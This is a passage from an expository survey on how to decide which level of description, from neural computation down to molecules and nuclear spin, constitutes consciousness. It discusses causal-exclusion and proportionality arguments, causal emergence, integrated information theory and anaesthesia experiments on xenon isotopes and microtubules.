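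Kistler objects that if a whole process is nothing but the chain of steps between its input and output, then each step is nothing but a chain of smaller steps, and so on until only a single chain at the lowest level remains. The higher levels become labels for stretches of that chain. This would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the account to find out which level matters. Kistler suggests that scientists instead experiment on each level with tools suited to it, such as a hair for the worm's head and an electrode for the neuron, and then combine the causal results into a model with several levels.

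It is also unclear what the input and output should be for consciousness. If they are a flash of light and the words "I saw a flash", then cells in the retina and the brain areas that control the tongue lie between them. These are constituents of the whole process of seeing and reporting, but most researchers don't think they are constituents of the experience. To exclude them, researchers would have to know where in the process the experience begins and ends.

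### Mckilliam on the prefrontal cortex

Mckilliam argues that consciousness researchers can use experiments in both directions without first agreeing on a definition of constitution. He treats matching results as a fallible guide to what constitutes an experience. Changing a picture of a face changes the viewer's experience, but changing her experience doesn't change the picture, so the picture is only a cause. The fusiform face area, a region of visual cortex, is a better candidate because it becomes more active when people experience a face, and stimulating it electrically can change how they see faces.

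He acknowledges several exceptions. Lighting a candle changes the amount of oxygen in a room, and changing the oxygen changes the flame, but we usually think of oxygen as a background condition. Myelin, the insulation around many nerve fibres, presents the opposite problem. It seems to be part of how the nerve works, and removing it slows the nerve's impulses, but an impulse has no detectable effect on the myelin.

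The most important exception for consciousness is the rat in the maze. Navigating engages the rat's motor cortex, and damage to the motor cortex makes the rat navigate worse. The motor cortex therefore passes the test in both directions, although it may only help the rat *show* what it remembers. A brain area that people need to report their experiences could pass for the same reason. Mckilliam concedes that mutual manipulability can't solve this problem and instead presupposes a solution.

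Mckilliam suggests looking at how specific and systematic an effect is. Cutting the electricity to a house silences the radio, but it also turns off the fridge. The radio's own switch affects only the radio, as does its volume knob, which also gives fine control over the sound. He thinks the primary visual cortex is more like a switch, because it influences whether other visual areas can affect experience, while the face area is more like a knob, because it affects a particular aspect of experience.

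Mckilliam then applies his approach to the prefrontal cortex. Researchers agree that it is crucial for intelligent behaviour and can influence experience, but disagree about whether it is part of what constitutes consciousness. They usually try to settle this by asking whether people could be conscious without it. Mckilliam thinks something can be part of what constitutes consciousness even if consciousness can occur without it.

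He compares the prefrontal cortex to a turbocharger, which uses a car's exhaust to push more air into the engine. The turbocharger responds when the driver revs the engine, and disabling it makes the car less powerful. So it is part of the mechanism that turns the wheels in a car that has one, even though many cars run without one. The starter motor is only a cause of the wheels' turning, because revving the engine has no effect on it.

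The prefrontal cortex also passes the test in both directions for a person's overall state of consciousness, such as being awake, dreaming or under anaesthetic. Damage to it often leaves patients unable to pursue goals, and researchers have woken anaesthetised rats by stimulating it chemically. In the other direction, its activity changes when people take psilocybin, receive an anaesthetic or realise that they are dreaming. Mckilliam concludes that in people with an intact prefrontal cortex, it is part of the mechanisms underlying consciousness, even if experience can occur without it.

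This conclusion depends on his defining states of consciousness partly by what they enable people to do, such as directing their attention and planning. By that definition, a patient who can no longer pursue goals has lost part of her state of consciousness, even if her experiences haven't changed. Someone who uses "consciousness" only for experience could accept all his evidence and still say that the prefrontal cortex merely influences it. The drug results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because psilocybin and anaesthetics act on the brain directly and could change prefrontal activity by one route and experience by another.

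Mckilliam's tests compare parts of the brain, whereas Prinz wanted to compare levels of description. A chip that did the prefrontal cortex's job would also pass the tests in both directions, so we can't use them to determine whether a part matters because it is made of neurons or because of what it computes.

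## Which level counts when more than one makes a difference?

Researchers can't change what a brain computes without also changing its neurons, so they need a rule for deciding which of the two levels made the difference to a person's reports. Philosophers proposed some of these rules to explain how a thought can cause an action when the neurons already seem enough to cause it. Other rules come from the mathematics of complex systems and from theories of consciousness.

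### Proportionality

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that only the lower level counts. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and a pattern of neural firing realizes the intention and is enough to make the monkey's arm move. According to Kim's "exclusion principle", if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it can also cause that effect. The intention supervenes on the firing, so by this principle it doesn't cause the arm to move.

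In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies reject Kim's principle using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Someone has trained a pigeon to peck at all red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. By Kim's principle, it pecked because the target was crimson, not because it was red, since being crimson was enough. But the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target as well, so an explanation that mentions crimson is too specific. Yablo holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring the effect about and no more specific.

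The monkey example comes from experiments in which Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The neurons encoded the plans in their average firing rates, and many different sequences of impulses have the same average rate. A particular sequence is therefore one of many that could encode the same intention, much as crimson is one of many shades of red.

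### List and Menzies's test

List and Menzies turn proportionality into two conditions. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if:

1. G occurs in all the situations with F that are most like the actual one.
2. G doesn't occur in any of the situations without F that are most like the actual one.

Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. The difference-maker is a dose of at least 150 milligrams. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because a patient who took 100 would have stayed ill. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because a patient who took 200 would have recovered too.

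Suppose that a mental state M has three possible neural realizers, N1, N2 and N3. On this occasion N1 realizes M, and the person acts. If N1 hadn't occurred, N2 would have realized M and produced the same act, so N1 fails the second condition and doesn't make the difference. M passes both conditions, and so does make the difference, provided that N3 would also have led to the act and that the person wouldn't have acted without M.

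The result reverses if the act is a very specific movement that only N1 produces. Suppose N2 could easily have realized M instead. Then N1 meets both conditions, but M fails the first, because in some very similar situations the person is in state M and doesn't make the movement.

Both levels count in another case, where the movement still depends on N1 but M would have occurred with N2 or N3 only if the situation had been quite different.

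| What produces the act | How easily N2 or N3 could have realized M | Does M make a difference? | Does N1 make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any realizer of M | Easily | Yes | No |
| Only N1 | Easily | No | Yes |
| Only N1 | Not easily | Yes | Yes |

The exclusion principle is therefore true of some systems and false of others, even if we replace "causally sufficient" with "makes a difference". When it is true, the higher level sometimes excludes the lower one, which is the opposite of what Kim expected.

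People seem to prefer causes that don't depend on fine details. David Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The rival candidate moves to another city, marries and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived, so they would never have died. But we are reluctant to say that the letter caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have broken the chain of events.

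The test gives an odd result when we apply it to the silicon duplicate. Suppose a woman burns her hand and says "ouch", and we ask whether it matters that her brain is made of neurons. In an ordinary hospital, the nearest situation in which she lacks neurons is one in which she has no working brain and says nothing, so her neurons make a difference, and so does the organisation they realize. But suppose surgeons had a perfect set of chips ready to take over at any moment. Without her neurons, she would have had the chips and still said "ouch", so her neurons no longer make a difference, even though nothing in her head has changed. Whether her neurons explain why she spoke might depend on what the surgeons had ready, but what her pain consists in surely doesn't.

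Kim would object to the whole approach, because he thinks of causation as production rather than dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it means only that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his not getting pregnant, although the pills make no difference.

*Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2018) raises a different problem. Even if M is the difference-maker, N1 still leads to the physical process that realizes the act, so something at each level ensures that the act occurs. The test identifies which property to mention in an explanation, but it doesn't show that the other property has no effect.

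### Pettit's program model

Philip Pettit's "program model" gives each level a different causal role. A standard example is a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke a bond. The temperature of the water ensured that some molecule would do this, so another would have broken the glass if that one hadn't.

On Pettit's definitions in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, a higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer at any lower level leads to a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer at that level would have done so too. The property *makes a difference* if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence.

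This is more demanding than List and Menzies's test, which covers only the most similar situations. In the last row of the table, M makes a difference even though N2 and N3 wouldn't have produced the movement, but M doesn't program for the movement if we count N2 and N3 as possible realizers.

The computer game Pong reveals a weakness in the model. When the picture of the ball touches the picture of the paddle, the ball bounces. Any state of the machine that displays the contact also leads to a bounce, so the contact programs for the bounce. But the picture of the contact doesn't help produce the bounce, because the code controls both. If someone intervened in Woodward's sense, by painting a ball next to the paddle on the glass, no bounce would follow. Experience might be related to speech in the same way, programming for what people say without helping to produce it.

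### Effective information

These tests give yes-or-no answers, but some researchers have tried to measure how much causal work each level does. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called effective information. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and records what it does next. Effective information is the number of bits that her choice of state carries about the next one:

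effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once we know which state she chose.

Hoel's example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. The eighth state always leads back to itself.

If the experimenter chooses all eight equally often, all eight are also equally likely to come next, which gives an uncertainty of log₂8 = 3 bits. If she chose one of the first seven, log₂7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty remain. If she chose the eighth, none remains. So

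effective information = 3 − (7/8 × 2.81 + 1/8 × 0) ≈ 0.54 bits.

Now describe the same system with only two states, "one of the seven" and "the eighth". Each always leads back to itself. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂2 = 1 bit, and none remains once we know the choice:

effective information = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The coarser description leaves out detail but has more effective information, because the detail was only noise. Hoel calls this gain "causal emergence". The gap widens as the number of states grows. If 999 states lead at random to one another and one state always leads to itself, the detailed description has about 0.01 bits of effective information, while the two-state description still has 1 bit.

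The whole gain in this example comes from how often the experimenter chooses each state. She chooses the eighth state one time in eight in the detailed version but half the time in the coarse version. If she chose it one time in eight in both versions, the two-state description would also give 0.54 bits. Hoel (2025) acknowledges in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that critics have objected to the requirement that she choose all states equally often.

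His newer theory replaces effective information with a score between 0 and 1. The score combines how reliably each state leads to a particular next state with how much the next states differ between starting states. The eight-state description scores 0.18 and the two-state description scores 1. If the experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight in both versions, the two-state description still scores 0.54, so the gain shrinks but doesn't disappear.

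#### Several scales at once

Hoel also gave up his original claim that only the scale with the most effective information matters causally. He now credits each scale with whatever it adds to the scales below it. In one system he analyses, the most detailed description contributes 0.14 out of a total of 0.41, the coarsest contributes 0.18, and the scales in between contribute the rest.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to every possible way of grouping a system's states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and most of these are useless, like a description of a computer that mixes bits of unrelated transistors. In a six-state example, the most detailed description scores 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while another grouping with the same number of groups lowers it to 0.13. In a five-state system, only 5 of the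 52 possible descriptions add anything.

Some systems have one dominant scale, and Jansma and Hoel show how to build a system with only one emergent scale. In other systems, many scales contribute causally. If brains are like that, a theorist who identified consciousness with whichever level contributes causally would still have several levels to choose from after measuring their contributions.

### The choice of grain in integrated information theory

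Under integrated information theory, only one level can count. According to the theory, every experience is definite, so the physical system that has it must also have definite boundaries and be made of definite units. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* lists candidate units ranging from brain regions down to quarks, with states that could change over minutes or microseconds.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, describe how to find the right units. They compare systems by φₛ, which measures how much a system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts would do separately. To calculate it, they divide the system where the division makes the least difference. They then look for the set of units with a higher φₛ than any system that overlaps with it, at any grain. They justify this with the principle that, among competing systems, the one that actually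 exists is the one that "exists the most".

The simplest example from Marshall and colleagues has two units, A and B, which are both off. If both were on, each would have a 95 per cent chance of being on at the next step. Otherwise, each has a chance of only 5 or 6 per cent. Neither unit has any integrated information on its own, and together they have a φₛ of 0.005. Marshall and colleagues then treat the pair as one larger unit with two states. There are 14 ways to assign the pair's four combined states to those two states, and the best of them gives a unit that tends to stay in the same state. This larger unit has a φₛ of 0.788, so it is the one that counts.

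The theory doesn't allow just any grouping. In another example, each unit has a φₛ of 0.024, but two weakly connected neighbours together have only 0.005. The pair is so weakly integrated that the theory forbids treating it as one unit. The units in a system can differ in size, however. Part of a conscious system might consist of single neurons and another part of groups of neurons, in which case the question of which level counts would have no simple answer.

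This rule could also treat a person and her silicon duplicate differently. Suppose the rule selects neurons as the units in her brain. The duplicate's chips might affect one another exactly as her neurons do, but circuits inside a chip might form a system with a higher φₛ. Under the theory, the organisation they share would then give the duplicate no experience. The unfolding argument shows that the duplicate's reports couldn't settle whether the theory is right.

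The choice of grain also depends on the exact definition of φₛ, which theorists are still changing. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* returns to the example of A and B with a revised measure to check whether the larger unit can still have the higher φₛ.

### Information closure theory

*Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* begins with a woman reaching for a cup. She is aware of the cup and of her intention, but not of the voltage in any of her neurons. Individual neurons are noisy, while her experience is stable. There are also coarser scales than the one she is aware of. The theory is meant to explain why the contents of experience match only one of these scales.

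Its answer relies on informational closure. *Software in the natural world* (2024) defines a description as informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as possible, so that knowing the finer details wouldn't help. Software is like this, since we can often follow what a program will do next without checking the voltages in the processor. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) gives a version of the condition as

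I(Y′ : X | Y) = 0,

where Y is the coarse state now, Y′ is the coarse state at the next step, and X is the detailed state now. The formula says that X adds no information about Y′ to what Y already provides.

Hoel's eight-state system shows the difference between a closed description and an open one. If we group the first seven states together, the description is closed, because a system in any of the seven will stay in the group. If we instead group states 1 to 6 together and pair state 7 with state 8, the description is open, because the probability of leaving the pair depends on which of its two states the system is in. That probability is 6/7 from state 7 and zero from state 8.

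*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) treats closed descriptions as self-contained "emergent levels". But closure alone can't identify the level of consciousness, because the most detailed description is always closed, and so is a useless one that lumps every state together. Information closure theory therefore requires the closure to be "non-trivial", meaning that the process must also carry information about its surroundings. This excludes the useless description, but several useful ones could still meet the requirement.

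Hoel objects that closure shows only that a description is valid, not that it adds anything causally. Suppose a system has eight states and each one always leads back to itself. Grouping them into two sets of four gives a closed description, but it adds nothing to the detailed one, which was already perfectly reliable.

Alice's case is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who accepts Block's distinction between experience and access could say that the theory explains only which information she can report, not what makes up her experience.

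### From explaining behaviour to constituting experience

We need a further step to get from any of these rules to a conclusion about what experience is made of. Proportionality picks the pattern of switching as the explanation of the adding machine's sums, and the relays as the explanation of its hum. With consciousness, the effects we can observe are reports and actions, so proportionality picks the level that best explains those. That is also the level of experience only if experience, like the sums, depends on the pattern rather than on the parts that carry it out.

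The level can also depend on which report we choose. A person who says "It's red" would usually have said the same about scarlet or crimson. If she says "It's crimson" instead, the difference-maker is something finer. We can't tell from either report whether her experience depends on anything finer than she can put into words.

In Hoel's example of a thermostat, the room's temperature explains the reading better than the exact position and speed of every air molecule does, because many other combinations of positions and speeds would have given the same reading. So an explanation can leave out the details of the molecules' motion even though the temperature consists in that motion. Likewise, the best explanation of a person's behaviour might leave out the details of her neurons even if her experience consisted in something that neurons do.

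A measure of causal work isn't a measure of consciousness. Hoel calculates that a light switch has 1 bit of effective information about its bulb, and that a dial with 256 settings has 8 bits about a bulb with 256 brightnesses. Nobody thinks this makes the dial more conscious than the switch. Proponents of integrated information theory try to connect causal work to consciousness by starting from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and definite. A critic can agree that experience is definite but deny that it must therefore belong to the system with the highest φₛ. Someone who agrees with Papineau that our concept of pain is vague might doubt this because they won't expect a measurement to identify a single correct candidate.

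*Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* takes this further step explicitly. It compares experience to the shape of a water molecule, whose two bonds meet at about 104.5 degrees. The oxygen atom attracts electrons from each hydrogen atom. In a straight molecule the two pulls would cancel out, but the bend leaves one side more negative than the other, which helps explain why water is liquid at room temperature. The shape is multiply realizable, since a plastic model can have it too, but it still has causal effects of its own.

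Synchrony, in which neurons fire in step with one another, could be a similar pattern in time. So if synchrony is partly constitutive of consciousness, experience can be multiply realizable and still have effects of its own. Recordings of synchrony accompanying experience show only a correlation, so they don't establish that synchrony is partly constitutive of consciousness.

### Intrinsic computational functionalism

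Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, examine how far a functionalist can get without assuming the answer. They respond to critics who say that computation depends on an observer's interpretation, since someone could read the same series of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock-market prices. They accept that consciousness can't depend on such interpretations, and argue that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on a structure that the system has whether or not anyone describes it.

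They propose two conditions that any such structure must meet:

- *It doesn't depend on labels.* Renaming the system's parts leaves it unchanged, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the axes of a graph.
- *It shows up under intervention.* The system's parts constrain one another, and changing one of them has characteristic effects on what happens next.

A network that stores several patterns and settles into one of them meets both conditions. If someone slightly disturbs a single unit, the network returns to the same pattern, but a larger disturbance can send it to another. A table that merely lists the network's outputs doesn't meet the conditions, because changing an entry reveals no similar tendency to self-correct. Ma and Kanai regard the conditions as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so they don't suggest that the network is conscious.

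They then distinguish three choices a scientist makes. The names she chooses for the states are arbitrary. She also chooses where the system ends, what its variables are and which interventions to consider, and experiments can show that she has chosen badly. The third choice is the grain, such as single neurons or groups of them. Once she has settled on the variables, the interventions and a criterion such as maximum effective information, the system determines which grain best meets that criterion.

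But she still has to choose the criterion. Ma and Kanai note that different criteria can select different grains in the same system, and that the choice depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They think scientists can compare the predictions of rival theories with brain activity and behaviour. That could eliminate criteria that make bad predictions about people, but it couldn't decide between two criteria that give the same results for people and different results for their duplicates, which is the multiple-kinds problem again.

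Ma and Kanai also leave open whether any such criterion could be enough. Their example, which resembles Block's simulated freezing, is a simulated chloroplast. It doesn't make glucose, because that takes real chemistry, and consciousness may or may not be like glucose in this respect. They say that picking out the relevant level by causal structure alone is "a substantive commitment rather than a demonstrated conclusion". A defender of biology can therefore accept all their measurements of a brain's causal structure and still hold that experience requires the chemistry.

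## What experiments on the brain have shown

Neuroscientists can change an animal's brain at many levels, from whole regions down to single molecules, and watch for signs that the animal is still conscious. They are rarely trying to answer Prinz's question, but their results show which parts of his procedure are feasible.

### Difference-makers instead of correlates

Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, argue that researchers should look for the difference-makers of consciousness instead of its neural correlates. They say that a correlate is usually defined as sufficient for an experience, which doesn't fit what researchers do. A typical experiment compares people seeing a face with people seeing a house, and finds that the fusiform face area is more active in the first group. This doesn't show that activity in the face area is sufficient for seeing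 a face, because the comparison leaves out any activity that both experiences need. Nobody expects that electrically stimulating a piece of the face area in a dish would make it experience a face.

Their main criticism is that the search for correlates treats consciousness like a Lite-Brite, a toy in which children push coloured pegs into a light box to make a glowing picture. This involves three assumptions:

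- *Autonomy:* whether some neural activity produces a certain experience doesn't depend on what else the person is experiencing. A red peg stays red whatever pegs surround it.
- *Uniqueness:* a single neural element determines whether the person has the experience. The only way to change the colour at one spot is to change the peg there.
- *Uniformity:* a change in the person's overall state, such as from waking to dreaming, affects all experiences alike and doesn't change which activity goes with which experience. A brighter bulb lights up every peg.

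Klein and colleagues doubt that the brain works like this, but they worry more that researchers who make this assumption won't run the experiments that could prove it wrong. Geneticists made progress by giving up a similar picture. They still name fruit-fly genes after eye colours, such as "vermilion", but nobody thinks the vermilion gene could produce a vermilion eye by itself. The name describes what happens when the gene changes and the rest of the genome stays the same.

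Let R be the pattern of activity in a brain region and E some aspect of experience. R is a difference-maker for E if some intervention on R would change E. Whereas a correlation relates only R and E, difference-making relates two patterns and two experiences: having pattern R₁ rather than R₂ makes the person have experience E₁ rather than E₂. One group of neurons can therefore make several differences. For example, having R₁ rather than R₂ might make a face look young instead of mature, while having R₁ rather than R₃ makes it look friendly instead of suspicious.

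The definition also allows for interactions. Suppose someone feels a suffocating paranoia only when he has taken marijuana and believes that the police are at the door. Taking away either the drug or the belief would remove the feeling, so both make a difference, although neither produces the feeling alone.

One objection is that difference-makers are too easy to find. For example, a well-lit banana makes a difference to whether someone experiences yellow. Klein and colleagues could exclude the banana by counting only constituents of experience, but they prefer to include it and call it uninformative, because many changes to the banana leave its colour the same and the same banana looks different under different lights. Activity in a colour area of the brain should be more tightly connected to the experience.

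The opposite objection is that difference-makers are too hard to find, because nobody can change one thing in a brain and keep everything else fixed. Defenders of the method reply that a claim about a difference-maker concerns what would happen if only that one thing changed, and that less controlled experiments can support it. Similarly, economists can learn something about the effects of raising the minimum wage even though they can't hold the rest of the economy fixed.

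This programme is less ambitious than Prinz's method. Researchers first catalogue difference-makers of all kinds and at all levels, then look for a theory that explains the catalogue, as the discovery of DNA helped explain the catalogue of genes. They would have to choose between levels at the second stage by looking for the best explanation. Chin's multiple-kinds problem then arises again, because a catalogue of human difference-makers would fit either kind.

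### Silencing and stimulating neurons

A list of neural difference-makers would also mix the constituents of an experience with the activity that leads to it. Miller argues that none of the standard techniques can separate the two.

His Jenga comparison showed that an experience may depend on neurons that aren't part of it, and may survive the silencing of neurons that are. Stimulation has a similar problem. If a person starts to see a face when researchers activate some neurons, those neurons may have triggered the constitutive activity further along.

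Miller thinks combining the two techniques would help. Researchers would first silence every group of neurons whose activity closely tracks the experience, but not whatever keeps the person awake. They would then activate the groups one at a time. If the experience returned when only one group was active, that group couldn't have produced it by passing signals to the others, because the others would still be silent. This would be strong evidence that the group was a constituent of the experience.

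The closest existing technique is optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them on or off. Miller expects it will be a long time before such precise methods can be used harmlessly in humans.

Even then, researchers couldn't find all the constituents, because once the experience had returned, activating a redundant constituent would make no more difference than activating neurons that had never been part of the experience. Silencing so much of the brain might also reorganise it, so that neurons that don't normally constitute the experience began to do so. The person would still need enough working brain to report what she saw. Even if everything went well and the researchers identified the right neurons, they wouldn't know whether the experience was constituted by the living cells or by the computation those cells carry out.

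### Xenon and nuclear spin

Anaesthetics allow much finer-grained tests. Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that barely reacts with anything. It has several isotopes, which have different numbers of neutrons, and some have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus act like a tiny magnet.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different xenon isotope. For each isotope, they estimated the concentration at which half the mice would lose the righting reflex, which turns an animal over when it is placed on its back. Because xenon is a weak anaesthetic, they gave it with 0.5 per cent isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, and then calculated the concentration needed with xenon alone.

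| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed with isoflurane | Calculated concentration for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The mice needed nearly 50 per cent more of the isotopes with spin, which makes those isotopes about 30 per cent less potent. The last column can't describe a real experiment, because the xenon concentration can't reach 105 per cent at normal pressure. The ratio between the two columns also implies that isoflurane supplied nearly four-fifths of the anaesthetic effect, if the effects of the two drugs add up.

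The experiment changed atomic nuclei in the drug, not in the brain. Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, note that the isotopes have the same outer electron shells and that xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 per cent. Li and colleagues calculated that all four isotopes are equally polarizable, meaning that an electric field distorts their electron clouds to the same degree. But levels above the nucleus did change in the mouse, since a mouse that turns over is using its nervous system differently from one that lies still.

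Li and colleagues suggested that xenon with nuclear spin might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anesthetic effect. If so, their result would support theories on which consciousness involves quantum mechanics. But spin could affect how xenon works as a drug without having anything to do with what consciousness is made of.

Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, explain the result by a chemical reaction involving two electrons with linked spins. A nearby magnetic nucleus can change the reaction's outcome. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, object that there is no evidence for these electron pairs at the sites where anaesthetics act. They propose that spin affects how xenon passes through chiral molecules, which are left- or right-handed,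 like gloves, and make up much of any living body. In their model, fewer of the atoms with spin reach the site where xenon acts, so the animal needs a higher dose.

The model reproduces a shift of about 50 per cent in the dose if the interaction energy is 50 millielectronvolts, a value Wang and Ozturk assumed based on measurements in other systems. The predicted difference in potency disappears if the energy is below about 20 millielectronvolts. The model therefore shows that this kind of explanation could work, but not that it is correct.

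They also point out that xenon and isoflurane act at the same site on a receptor in the brain, so a little xenon might keep isoflurane out and weaken its effect. In that case the effects of the two drugs wouldn't simply add up, and the calculated figures for xenon alone would be unreliable.

Nobody has settled whether the original finding is real. Neven and colleagues discuss what would follow "if confirmed", and Wang and Ozturk wrote in May 2026 that every interpretation, including theirs, depends on whether others can reproduce the finding. New Scientist (2024) described plans to test the isotopes on brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Phoenix Bioscience Core's *Google selects U of A for quantum research group* announced a further project on xenon isotopes at the University of Arizona. A difference between the isotopes' effects on organoids would show that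 spin affects how xenon suppresses neural activity, but not whether spin has any role in experience.

#### Calcium isotopes

Another experiment changed atoms in the brain itself. The physicist Matthew Fisher had proposed that nuclear spins inside clusters of calcium and phosphate help the brain process information. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a test of this idea in mice by Chen and colleagues in 2020. The researchers injected a calcium-binding substance into a fluid-filled space in the brain, which deepened the mice's anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed the effect, and calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none.

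This null result comes closer to Prinz's procedure than the xenon experiment does. The two isotopes have almost identical chemistry, so swapping them should leave the brain's cells and computations unchanged unless spin itself matters. Spin could affect experience without affecting how deeply a mouse is anaesthetised, but most people would dismiss that possibility on the grounds that nothing known about the brain gives calcium's spin a special role. Block would accept a null result on similar grounds when a virus replaces someone's DNA.

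### Microtubules

Microtubules are protein tubes that help support cells and act as tracks for moving materials inside them. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness arises from quantum events in the microtubules of neurons. If anaesthetics work by disrupting these events, a drug that stabilises microtubules should make animals harder to anaesthetise.

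Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. In repeated sessions before and after an injection of epothilone B, they put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the righting reflex. After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer. The researchers timing the rats didn't know when a rat had received the drug.

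The main weakness is that the drug sessions always came after the control sessions. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, so they might have taken longer anyway. Using pairs of sessions two days apart, Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for about 40 seconds of the delay, though the trend was too weak to distinguish from zero. They concluded that tolerance couldn't explain the full 69 seconds.

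Their other figures make this less reassuring. When they left out eight outlying measurements, the difference was still statistically significant, but the confidence interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds. A tolerance effect of 40 seconds could then explain nearly all of the difference. In another group, four rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of a series of sessions, though those sessions spanned about 70 days, much longer than the drug period. A comparison group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have separated the two explanations.

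The result has some independent support. Ma and Wang say that a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated it with different drugs that act on microtubules. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, calls the mouse study a dramatic confirmation. Evidence from surgery is weaker. Cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs needed more opioid painkillers during operations, but not significantly more anaesthetic. Ma and Wang still want independent laboratories to run larger studies and publish their plans in advance.

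If the effect is real, a molecular change influences how quickly isoflurane works. But Khan and colleagues timed the reflex and didn't record neural activity, so the result doesn't show that the change bypassed the levels above. They accept that disturbing microtubules could impair transport inside neurons, which could weaken the connections between them. They consider this less likely because other proteins already seem to explain how isoflurane affects synapses. But an anaesthetic can act by several routes, and the delay would be equally likely if microtubules only helped neurons do their usual work.

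### Other ways to resist an anaesthetic

Many unrelated changes also affect how well anaesthetics work. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* describes a mutation that prevents isoflurane from activating this receptor, a channel that releases calcium inside cells. Mice with the mutation resisted isoflurane, but they slept normally and showed no obvious changes in behaviour. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis* reports that destroying a group of inhibitory neurons in the brainstem also produced resistance without reducing sleep.

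*Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* also covers mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and astrocytes, brain cells that support neurons. Defects in one part of the mitochondria's machinery change how sensitive worms and mice are to anaesthetics. Activating astrocytes in one area of the mouse brainstem makes the anaesthetic isoflurane less effective and speeds up waking.

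If resistance showed that the altered part was a constituent of consciousness, all of these would be constituents, along with microtubules. More likely, many processes help keep an animal awake or help an anaesthetic take effect. Theorists could find a positive result of this kind for any molecule they favoured, so such results do little to support one theory over another.

Losing consciousness under anaesthesia and regaining it can depend on different things. When researchers removed a mitochondrial gene from the astrocytes of mice, the mice needed about as much anaesthetic as usual to lose consciousness, but the concentration had to fall further than usual before they woke up. Klein and colleagues insist on stating both sides of a contrast because something like this gene can make a difference to whether an anaesthetised mouse wakes up but little difference to whether an awake one loses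 consciousness.

### A reflex as a measure of consciousness

The xenon and microtubule experiments used the righting reflex as a proxy for consciousness. Researchers commonly do this because animals usually lose the reflex at around the anesthetic concentrations at which people stop responding to instructions. The reflex is easy to measure, but scientists don't all score it the same way. In the xenon experiment, mice were considered to have lost it if they failed to turn over within 10 seconds, while Khan and colleagues gave their rats 30 seconds.

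The reflex can also come and go when nothing else seems to change. In a study of *resistance to state transitions in responsiveness*, researchers repeatedly tested 60 mice at constant concentrations of three anaesthetics. The same mouse would sometimes turn over and sometimes not, depending partly on the drug and partly on how it had responded before. A single test therefore can't show how much an anaesthetic has affected an animal.

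The righting reflex and consciousness can each occur without the other. Rats can still turn themselves over after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, though many scientists think these rats have no experiences. A person under anaesthesia may lie completely still and later report a dream. A drug could therefore delay the loss of the reflex by acting on the brainstem or on the control of movement, without keeping the animal conscious any longer. The method assumes that behaviour tracks consciousness, and that assumption is much weaker here than in an experiment with a person who can describe what she sees.

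### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

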